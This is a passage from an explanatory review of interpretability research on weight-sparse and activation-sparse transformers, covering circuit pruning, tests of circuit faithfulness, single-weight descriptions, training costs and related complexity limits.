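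In the third task, the model has to track whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one attention head copies its name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again later, a second head uses that copy to retrieve the type. The researchers describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

| Behaviour | Parts in the explanation | Edges joining these parts to the rest of the model | The researchers' confidence |
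|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Confident |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Reasonably confident |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | They believe it from inspecting the circuit |

They say that the mechanisms of the second and third circuits would probably be difficult to trace without task-specific examples. Both tasks are still very simple, so the optimism about finding circuits without a task in mind rests on the easiest of the three. Outsiders can at least check the other two, since OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* makes public the weights of the model that contains them.

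### Circuit size and capability

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of this difference may come from counting edges rather than nodes. If a circuit in a dense model keeps ten channels and ten neurons that take input from them, nearly all of the 100 weights between them are nonzero, so the circuit has about 100 edges. The same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have only 15 edges. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. However, Drori doubts that the pruning recovers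 what the models actually compute.

Lowering L0 while keeping the total number of weights constant made circuits smaller but raised the loss, so legibility traded off against capability. Widening the model while keeping L0 constant made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

The researchers also used a second measure of simplicity, which was whether a circuit still worked when every node was forced to take one of just two values. An explanation such as "this node is active inside a nested list" is complete only if the node's exact strength doesn't matter. Many circuits still worked, and circuits in wider models generally did better. A higher L0 also helped, even though it makes circuits larger. The results were noisy, but they suggest that tightening the L0 limit can make a model's wiring simpler while making its individual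 parts harder to describe.

### Why widening the model helps

Widening a model at constant L0 increases the number of ways training can arrange the nonzero weights. A matrix with six weights, two of them nonzero, has 15 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes just under 4 bits. With 60 weights, two of them nonzero, there are 1,770 arrangements, and specifying one takes almost 11 bits.

In general, the number of ways to choose L0 nonzero weights out of *N* is

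*N*! ÷ (L0! × (*N* − L0)!)

and the number of bits needed to specify one of them is the base-2 logarithm of this. When L0 is much smaller than *N*, it is approximately

L0 × log₂(*eN* ÷ L0)

where *e* is about 2.718. For a million nonzero weights among 100 million, this gives 8.1 million bits. For a million among a billion, it gives 11.4 million. Gao and colleagues state only the general relationship, that the number of bits grows roughly as L0 × log *N*, and use it to explain why a wider model with the same L0 can do more.

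The connections also become easier to follow. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles its neurons, so if L0 stays the same, each neuron has about half as many connections on average. A neuron with fewer connections has less scope to contribute to unrelated computations.

Counting bits also shows how far the limit reduces a model's description length. If each nonzero weight takes 16 bits, a model with a million nonzero weights among a billion needs about 27 million bits to store their values and positions, compared with 16 billion for a dense model of the same width. But a small dense model with only a million weights needs 16 million bits, so if sparse models are easier to read than small dense ones, description length can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that much of a sparse model's description specifies which parts connect, and a person can draw and follow those connections.

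### Reading one weight at a time

All these circuits are for tasks that someone chose in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the individual weights of a sparse model have a meaning across all its training text. They set one weight to zero, recorded the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that identifies those tokens. For example, one weight in Gao's model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

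The researchers tested a description by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the description applied. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the description applies cuts the increase to 0.0001. The description then recovers 90% of the weight's effect. A description passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text. It also had to pass, on average, on ten new samples of text.

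| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same children's stories. The sparse model's weights were about six times as likely as the other model's to have a reliable description. In the two sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that affect the loss most had a reliable description.

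Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a neuron in Gao's model that responds to numbers. It has only nine nonzero input weights, some of which respond to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activations would call it a number detector and miss this distinction.

They conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but that majority includes the weights set to zero. About 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model failed the test. Some of these may have a meaning that a short function about nearby tokens can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the true share of nonzero weights with explanations could be higher. The share also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models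 stayed the same. Descriptions that pass the test cover when a weight matters but don't explain what it does.

### What sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues report that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

Setting most of a model's weights to zero does not necessarily make training faster, even though a computer can skip every multiplication by zero. Graphics chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered at random don't form solid blocks, so the chip either multiplies all the zeros too or falls back on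 its slower circuits. The program also has to compute an update for every weight during training, including those at zero, to find out which should become nonzero again. Widening a model therefore takes more computing even if L0, the number of nonzero weights, stays constant.

Better software could reduce some of this inefficiency. Gao and colleagues wrote faster routines that they didn't use in training, and they note that many of their models' neurons end up doing nothing, which wastes computing. Drori's version of the training code runs about three times as fast. But Gao and colleagues argue that even chips designed for sparse models couldn't match chips designed for dense ones, because the wiring needed to connect any weight to any input takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic.

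In other research, *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that sparse models matched dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. But it used the level of sparsity that made the best use of computing, so the result doesn't show whether models sparse enough for people to read would save computing too. Counting operations also leaves out the time a chip loses on scattered weights.

Size is the other obstacle. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than even GPT-2 Small has. Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

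For these reasons, Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models, the most capable of their day. The project's leader, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as leogao (2025), set the goal of a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty in their paper. They expect complex behaviours to have extremely large circuits at this level of detail, which people might need automated tools to read, and they say some behaviours may have no simple description.

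### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

Gao and colleagues propose two ways around the extra compute that sparse models need. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and catalogue the circuits that recur in them, so that researchers know what to look for in frontier models. This works only if dense and sparse models use similar mechanisms. As preliminary evidence, they report that sparse and dense models do badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict, so this is weak evidence of similar mechanisms.

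The other is to train a sparse model to explain just one narrow, important kind of behaviour in a particular dense model, such as deception or refusing requests. OpenAI also hopes for more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which might make those models practical to deploy.

For the second proposal, the sparse model's activations have to correspond to those of the dense model. Gao and colleagues do this with bridges, which are small translators placed before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that:

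- each model's translated activations match the other's
- the sparse model can take over from the dense one at any block and still predict the same next token as the dense model
- the dense model can take over from the sparse one in the same way

A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to divide them between the two models. The training covers only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

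They tested the bridges on two behaviours of a four-layer dense model. For the first, they gave the sparse and dense models a string that opened with a double quote. They found the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quote, set it to its value for a single quote, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. As they strengthened the change, the dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply.

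The second test used a channel that marks lines that start with words such as "if" or "while" and so end in a colon. Changing this channel made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon where none belonged, though the effect was weaker.

These tests show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model's activations that carries the right information and affects its output, but not that the dense model computes that information the same way the sparse model does. The dense model could detect the opening quote with completely different neurons and still respond to the change. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict failures in its dense partner, as the researchers did for bracket counting, and compare them with the failures of an unrelated dense model.

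Published sparse models with bridges to dense models are still small. The model card for *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* describes a two-layer model for children's stories, with one weight in 64 nonzero, but gives no results.

### Making existing models sparse

More recent attempts at larger scale mostly start from a trained dense model, which takes less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains existing models of up to 7 billion weights while limiting how many earlier tokens each attention head can draw on. The resulting models keep only about 0.4% of the links between tokens. Their weights remain dense, so the method makes it easier to see where information moves but not what the neurons do with it.

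The sparse model's circuits also differ from those of the original dense model. In GPT-2, only about 40–50% of their links matched the dense model's strongest links. The paper presents this as intended, because the extra training is supposed to reorganise the model into something simpler. The mismatch is fine for someone who plans to deploy the sparse model, but someone who uses its circuits to explain the dense model would get about half of the links wrong.

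Yan and colleagues split a dense model's matrices into sparse factors. They compared their version of GPT-2 Small with a model trained, like Gao's, with a limit on its nonzero weights. Both models had 26.77 million nonzero weights.

| | Sparse factors of GPT-2 Small | Sparse model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 20.6 million | 2.9 billion |
| Loss on new text | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| Circuits for comparing numbers and choosing pronouns | Effective | About as effective |
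| Circuits for the indirect object and for completing code documentation | Effective | Removing them did little or no harm |

The token count leaves out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but anyone who wants to explain GPT-2 can start from the trained model. For this purpose, splitting up the existing weights seems to take much less training than making a new sparse model.

We can learn less from the comparison about which method produces more legible circuits. The model trained from scratch had only about 68% of its weights at zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao's sparsest models, and it had no limit on its activations. Each of its neurons still had hundreds of connections, so a failure to find clean circuits there is only weak evidence against the much sparser models that Gao and colleagues could read.

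## Tests of whether the sparse circuits are real

A circuit that survives OpenAI's pruning can do its task, but the full model may do the task another way. The model does much worse without the circuit, so the circuit's nodes matter, but this doesn't show that the other nodes are irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their average values is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

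### A replication on simple stories

In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using models trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories instead of Python code. All the models had two layers. The dense one had 1.4 million weights, and the three sparse ones had between 0.5 million and 1.3 million nonzero weights. In the sparsest, one weight in 500 was nonzero. He pruned them on three tasks:

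- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence
- choosing a full stop or a question mark to end a sentence

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

The circuits also looked legible. In the punctuation circuit, for example, an attention head gives more weight to earlier words. It copies a positive signal from words such as "do" and a negative one from pronouns, so "do you" comes out positive and "you do" comes out negative. This lets the circuit recognise a question by its word order. Drori then compared the pruned circuits with the full models they came from and found four kinds of mismatch.

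### Where the circuits and the full models differ

Pruning can find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Drori made up a nonsense task in which a sentence such as "when Rita went to the woods" had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether it is real. But even a model with only 1,000 nodes has about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30, and a search for low loss among them may well find one that does a simple task by accident. Drori cites earlier research in which similar methods performed well on image tasks even when the network's weights were random.

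A circuit can also omit a step that the model uses. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. In the pruned pronoun circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, because pruning removed all the nodes that direct its attention. The circuit still works because the values the head copies are close to zero for everything except names. Suppose the name has a value of 1 and the seven other tokens have values of 0. The head would output 0.95 with 95% of its attention on the name and 0.125 with equal attention, which is weaker but still has the right sign. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the model never directs its attention to the name, and would expect the signal to fade in longer sentences, which need not happen in the full model.

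Nodes can change their meaning when pruning removes the nodes that feed into them. One node in the circuit for "him" and "her" was negative on female names after pruning, but in the full model it was positive on male names. At the end of the sentence, another node indicated the gender of the first person mentioned, but only in the pruned model. A node in the punctuation circuit separated questions from statements only after pruning. A reader who looked only at the pruned model would mislabel all these nodes.

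The last mismatch concerns new inputs. In the second pronoun task, the right answer matches the gender of the first person, and Drori pruned the model using only sentences about one man and one woman. Two rules fit all of those sentences:

| First person | Second person | Right answer | Match the first person | Choose the opposite of the second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
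| Rita | Alex (male) | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex (male) | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the two people differed in gender and 81% of the time when they didn't, so it can't rely only on choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong, because pruning had found only the opposite-gender rule. All the runs used the same model, task and settings, so a researcher who ran the program once could have published either explanation.

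Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning set would presumably prevent this mistake. But researchers would have to think of the distinction first, which is easier for pronouns than for a behaviour they don't yet understand.

### Why removing parts can mislead

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who splits models' weights into parts reported similar problems and suggested that they arise because pruning a large network can remove important parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose three parts contribute to the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. Part A adds 2, part B adds 4 and part C subtracts 4. Pruning can remove B and C because the total is still 2 without them.

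| Parts kept | Score | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 88% |
| A | 2 | 88% |
| A and C | −2 | 12% |
| A and B | 6 | 99.8% |

If the program removes B and C together, nothing seems to change, and A looks like the whole mechanism, even though removing B alone would make the model choose the wrong answer. The program can also lower the loss by removing only C, which leaves a circuit that performs better than the model it is supposed to explain.

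Rescaling can hide a loss too. These models use layer normalisation before each step and again before the output, which divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose the final activations have a size of 10 and ten nodes each contribute 0.3 toward the right answer. After rescaling, their combined contribution is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and also removes most of the other activity, the size might fall to 1. The rescaled contribution is then still 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3, even though pruning has removed nine tenths of the original signal.

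Drori tested this by making the pruned model divide by the same sizes as the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the small ones had depended on rescaling. But using the full model's sizes didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the task with two people, circuits from a model with 3,072 channels did better on same-gender sentences, while those from a model with 1,024 channels did worse. This surprised Drori, who suggests that the settings he chose for each model may have been lucky or unlucky.

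He also tried measuring faithfulness directly. He ranked the nodes by how much the loss rose when he removed each one from the full model, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits he tested did poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no recognisable meaning, so he suspects that they just keep the activations in their normal range. If he is right, a circuit could leave them out and still describe the interesting part of the computation.

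### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

As a remedy, the researcher in the discussion proposed removing random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, or having an adversary choose the subset whose removal does the most damage. If the parts outside the circuit don't matter, it should make no difference which of them remain. In the example above, an adversary could remove B and keep C, which would show that A is not the whole mechanism.

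In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) tested this on a dense four-layer model with 67 million weights. They split 24 of its weight matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The adversary is an optimisation program that can turn down any part outside the circuit, fully or partly, to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible.

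One example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Ordinary pruning produced a circuit with 6 parts for this prediction, and pruning with random and adversarial removal produced one with 150. The table gives the probability of "her" for each circuit.

| What happens to the parts outside the circuit | 6-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
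|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Each turned down by a random amount | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Turned down by the adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit seems excellent under random removal but fails the adversarial test. Random removal probably misses the problem because the helpful and harmful effects of many parts tend to average out. The full model's lower probability is another warning sign, since a faithful circuit shouldn't do much better than the model. Braun and colleagues explain that the six parts don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words.

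The small circuit is badly incomplete, but it identifies real causes of the prediction. Its six parts correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit. One pathway carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The small circuit also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

Sometimes a small circuit leaves out something essential. After "< u , v", the model should close the bracket with ">". Ordinary pruning gave a circuit of 14 parts for this task, and pruning with an adversary gave one of 158. The earliest attention outputs in the larger circuit are in layer 1 (counting from 0). Removing them from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. The adversarial test of the larger circuit gave a similar result, 0.021. But when Braun and colleagues used the ordinary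 test, which keeps only the circuit and removes everything else, taking out those outputs left the probability close to 1. That test would have led a reader to dismiss a layer that the model depends on.

An adversary can also be too strong. Braun and colleagues measured how far the adversary could push the model's predictions from the originals, where 0 means no difference. The distance was 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching for the most damaging removals and 25 after 160 rounds. With enough searching, an adversary can combine thousands of tiny effects that would normally cancel out. The proofs that Gross and colleagues studied had a similar problem, because they had to allow for every small error pointing in the worst direction. Braun and colleagues don't think a faithful circuit has to survive every possible attack. The researcher who proposed the method suggests limiting the adversary to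 one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit chance effects in each one.

The size of a circuit therefore depends on how strong an adversary it has to withstand, and there is no agreed standard. Another method, causal scrubbing, replaces a node's activation with its activation on a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. For example, if a node only records the type of quotation mark, its activation from one double-quoted string should work just as well in another. Gao and colleagues say some version of causal scrubbing is necessary for full confidence in their circuits. Drori thinks the idea is promising but may be too strict.

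### What the replication says about OpenAI's circuits

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a bad idea. He warns against looking only for the smallest circuit with the lowest loss, which can lead to appealing but wrong explanations. He recommends developing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to score well on it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

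His results don't apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because he ablated nodes by setting them to zero, while they set them to their averages. Zeroing can disrupt the rest of the model more, because zero is an unusual value for a node that is normally active. He chose it early on because it almost always gave much smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages may have given more faithful ones. With averages, the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Another commenter on his post had generally found that zeroing gave larger circuits, so the effect on circuit size seems to depend on the model or the method.

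The best evidence for OpenAI's circuits is still that the bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. The faulty circuits Drori found would fail this kind of test, since they predict mistakes on same-gender sentences that the full model mostly gets right. But the bracket-counting circuit's success supports only that circuit, not the finding that sparse models' circuits are about 16 times smaller than dense models'.

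The same pruning method produced the dense circuits in that comparison, so its flaws affect both sides. If they affect both equally, the sparse circuits are still smaller, although the true sizes may be much larger than the published ones. But the flaws may not affect both equally, because a dense model has many more connections through which effects can cancel out, and pruning might exploit them more.

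Other methods need similar checks. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his pruned circuits because they aren't pruned to reduce the loss, but he calls for a test. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one way the graphs can fail, using a toy model whose true mechanism was known. A cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several direct ones that give the same output. If this happened with the question about Dallas, the graph might show Dallas promoting Austin directly even though the model had first identified the state as Texas. The toy model doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

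### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test single weights without pruning. They remove one weight and leave the rest of the model in place, so the program can't remove anything else to compensate. A language model then writes a rule for when the weight matters.

Each rule is judged by two numbers. Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. The inverse score is the share that returns when the weight is restored everywhere else. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse score near 0. Its overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse score.

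For example, removing the weight that matters on "import" and "from" raised the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it on those two words recovered the full effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none, so the rule scored about 1. A rule that applied to a random 40% of the text would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse score of about 0.6, so its overall score would be 0.4. A rule may cover at most half of the text, so random rules should score no more than about 0.5, well below the 0.75 needed to pass.

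A weight may score badly because the rules are too simple to describe what it does. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from writing a closing quote while it is still inside a string. The best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the rule also use the eight previous tokens raised the score to 0.83.

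The pass rates of 15% and 9.6% for the two sparse models, and 1.5% and 0.4% for the two dense ones, come from the strictest test. Other versions of the paper give higher figures. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 conference version, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those rates match the results of a weaker test that checks each rule on only one new sample of text. The abstract of the July version gives 12–31% for the sparse models.

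A rule can pass on a single sample by luck. For example, a rule with a true score of 0.70 would reach 0.75 on about three samples in ten if its measured score typically varied by about 0.1 from sample to sample. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the samples, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, but only 47% did in Pythia. The strictest test uses ten samples and requires the average score to pass and to be reliably better than chance. It roughly halved the pass rates for the sparse models and eliminated most of the passes for the dense ones.

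Trying more rules doesn't close the gap between sparse and dense models. The researchers kept the best of 100 candidate rules for each weight. The pass rate for sparse models rose with the number of candidates and levelled off at about 100 candidates, while the rate for dense models stayed low even with 150. This difference in pass rates is better evidence than the comparison of circuit sizes that sparse models are more legible, because it doesn't depend on pruning or the choice of tasks.

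But it falls far short of a legible model. Only about a quarter of even the most influential weights pass, so a circuit with nine such connections would have reliable rules for about two of them, on average. Most of the rules also just check whether the current token is on a short list. They can't show how several weights work together to process a sentence or a program.

Pruning can make a circuit look too small, but testing weights one at a time can also miss circuits with built-in backups. If two weights do the same job, removing either may barely change the loss, so both look unimportant. An adversary that removes several weights together could find such backups, but someone would then have to describe what the group does.

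Even a good description of a neuron can leave much unexplained. One neuron in Drori's sparse model becomes active on verbs of speech, such as "whispered", and has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation and three to more specific patterns. These 20 rules are much more informative than calling the neuron a detector of speech verbs, although some fall short of the passing score. The effects of the other 66 weights were too small to measure individually, and the test can't show whether they matter together.

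## Other limits on complexity, and limits combined with checkpoints

Setting most weights to zero simplifies the connections between a model's parts. Researchers have also limited how many neurons can be active at once, the size of the decision tree needed to imitate the model, and which operations the model can use. Others have proposed limiting the size of a model's modules. These limits differ in what they make legible and in their drawbacks.

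### Limiting the number of active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active in each MLP of a small language model. The MLP computes all its neurons as usual, keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If *K* is 2 and five neurons have activations of 0.2, 3, 0, 1.1 and 0.9, the MLP keeps 3 and 1.1. A reader then needs to know only what those two neurons do. The model is trained with this limit from the start, whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates a finished model's activations using only a few nonzero values.

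They trained 35 models on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers, 256 channels and 256 × *M* neurons per layer, where the width multiplier *M* ranges from 1 to 64. *K* is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer, and at most 8 of them are active at any token.

GPT-4o-mini scored the legibility of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the usual way, by describing each one and testing the description on 20 new texts. Guessing would score 0.5.

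| Model | Width multiplier | Active neurons allowed per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest dense model | 1 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss as the sparse one | 4 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width as the sparse one | 32 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Main sparse model | 32 | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model from 1 to 32 raised the score by 0.10, and limiting the active neurons raised it by a further 0.20. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that image units that activate on fewer images were no easier to interpret, but had not studied models trained under such a limit.

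Automated scores can mislead, and this one gives more weight to strong activations because the test oversampled texts that activated a neuron strongly. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable meaning for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. One neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". It also responds, at a tenth of its peak, to words such as "that" and "it" in sentences where nothing surprising follows.

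### Small circuits for single predictions

The model gives "eat" a probability of 98% as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues added neurons to a circuit until it gave "eat" at least 95% of that probability with all other MLP neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough. One of them represents hunger, and changing its activation to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

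They repeated this for 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reached the 95% target, and the median size was 12. They also removed each circuit from the full model to see how much of the word's original probability was left.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability from the circuit alone, relative to the full model | Probability left after removing the circuit |
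|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| door | 49 | 95% | 2% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

Three neurons can produce "mirror" on their own, but the model can produce it almost as well without them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. The three-neuron circuit is therefore a sufficient explanation, but it leaves out most of what the model does.

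These circuits are easier to find than those in the weight-sparse models because each covers only one prompt. They also leave the attention heads alone, so they don't explain how information about Jack's hunger reaches the end of the sentence. Because the method sets the other neurons to zero, Drori's doubts about his own pruned circuits apply here too.

### What the limit on activations costs

Korznikov and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the final loss of their models well:

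loss ≈ 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, which is about 1.03. To cancel that increase, the width has to grow by a factor of

8^(0.015 ÷ 0.038) ≈ 2.3.

The factor ranges from about 1.9 to 3.0 when calculated at the ends of the paper's confidence intervals for the two exponents. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that moderate widening can make up for strong sparsity.

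That figure compares one sparse model with another. The main sparse model is 8 times as wide as the dense model with the same loss. The formula gives a roughly similar ratio if we count all 1,024 neurons in each layer of the dense model as active. Going from 1,024 active neurons to 8 is a 128-fold cut, for which the formula gives about 6.8 times the width.

Running the model also takes more computation, because it has to compute all 8,192 activations in a layer to find the largest eight. Even if it skips every zero afterwards, its MLPs perform about four times as many multiplications per token as those of the dense model. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons for each token, already widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. Inactive neurons are another problem in very wide models. With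 *M* at 64 and *K* at 8, almost 23% of the neurons were never or almost never active.

This takes much less computing than weight sparsity, which needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing of a dense model, but it also simplifies the model less. The weights and attention heads remain dense. The largest model in the study has about 42 million MLP weights, so nobody knows yet whether the formula holds for models thousands of times larger.

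### A model with known parts as a test for other tools

Because each MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, researchers can check whether a tool recovers those vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, and gave both the correct number of features and *K*. They measured how closely the direction of each true vector matched that of the nearest vector the tool found, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47.

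The autoencoder therefore did poorly under conditions that should have suited it. Someone who uses one on a large dense model doesn't know the right number of features and can't check the result against the truth. Being able to make that check is a reason to build limited models, even if they are never good enough to deploy.

They also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse one, and identified which sparse neurons each dense neuron represented. A typical dense neuron mostly represented about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts with expressions of time. This supports the idea that superposition is a compressed form of a wider, sparser network, although a network trained to copy a sparse one is more likely to fit that description than an ordinary model.

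### Features that a limit can hide

An earlier paper, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), set a gentler limit on activations. It replaced the fixed rule that each neuron applies to its sum with one that also depends on the other neurons in the layer. The new rule multiplies each neuron's value by *eˣ* ÷ ∑*eˣ*, where *x* is that value and ∑ adds up *eˣ* for every neuron in the layer. In a layer of three neurons with values of 4, 1 and 0, the outputs would be about 3.7, 0.05 and 0, so the strongest neuron keeps most of its value while the second almost disappears.

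In blinded tests, significantly more neurons seemed to have a readily understandable meaning, and the model performed about as well as before. But *Softmax Linear Units* also reports evidence that the change made some features easier to interpret by hiding others, which became even harder to interpret. The output of 0.05 shows how this could happen. It is too small for a reader to notice, but later layers can still amplify and use it. The LessWrong essay *Interpretability Isn't Free* takes the result as a hint that part of the problem can't be solved.

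The limit in the Sparse Transformer blocks this route by setting the weaker neurons to exactly zero, but superposition can persist elsewhere. The 8,192 neurons in a layer all write to a residual stream with only 256 channels, so the directions they write in have to overlap, and the attention heads read from that same stream. The score of 0.866 measures only the neurons, so it would not fall if the residual stream became harder to read.

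### Penalising a network that a small tree can't imitate

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that had already finished training. They didn't change the network, so nothing kept its decisions simple enough for a small tree. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, added the size of the tree to the network's training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × average path length

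To calculate the average path length, they ran the network on its training examples, trained a tree to reproduce its yes-or-no answers, and counted the questions on each example's path through the tree. If three quarters of patients go through two questions and the rest go through six, the average is three. A larger λ pushes the network toward decisions that a smaller tree can imitate.

Like the switches in OpenAI's pruning program, the path length has no useful slope, so Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights and used the slope of that estimate. On a speech task, updating the estimator nearly doubled the time for one pass through the data. They updated it only once every 25 passes, which added less than 4% to the total training time.

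They tested the method on speech recordings and on medical records, including those of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They scored each network by the chance that it would assign a higher risk to a random patient who had an outcome, such as needing a ventilator, than to a random patient who didn't. When the trees used an average of 2 to 10 questions per prediction, this method scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than ordinary penalties on the size of the weights.

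A sepsis specialist found the tree for ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for in-hospital deaths predicted a high risk for some young patients with no organ failure. That odd result led the researchers to consider how factors missing from the data might have affected training.

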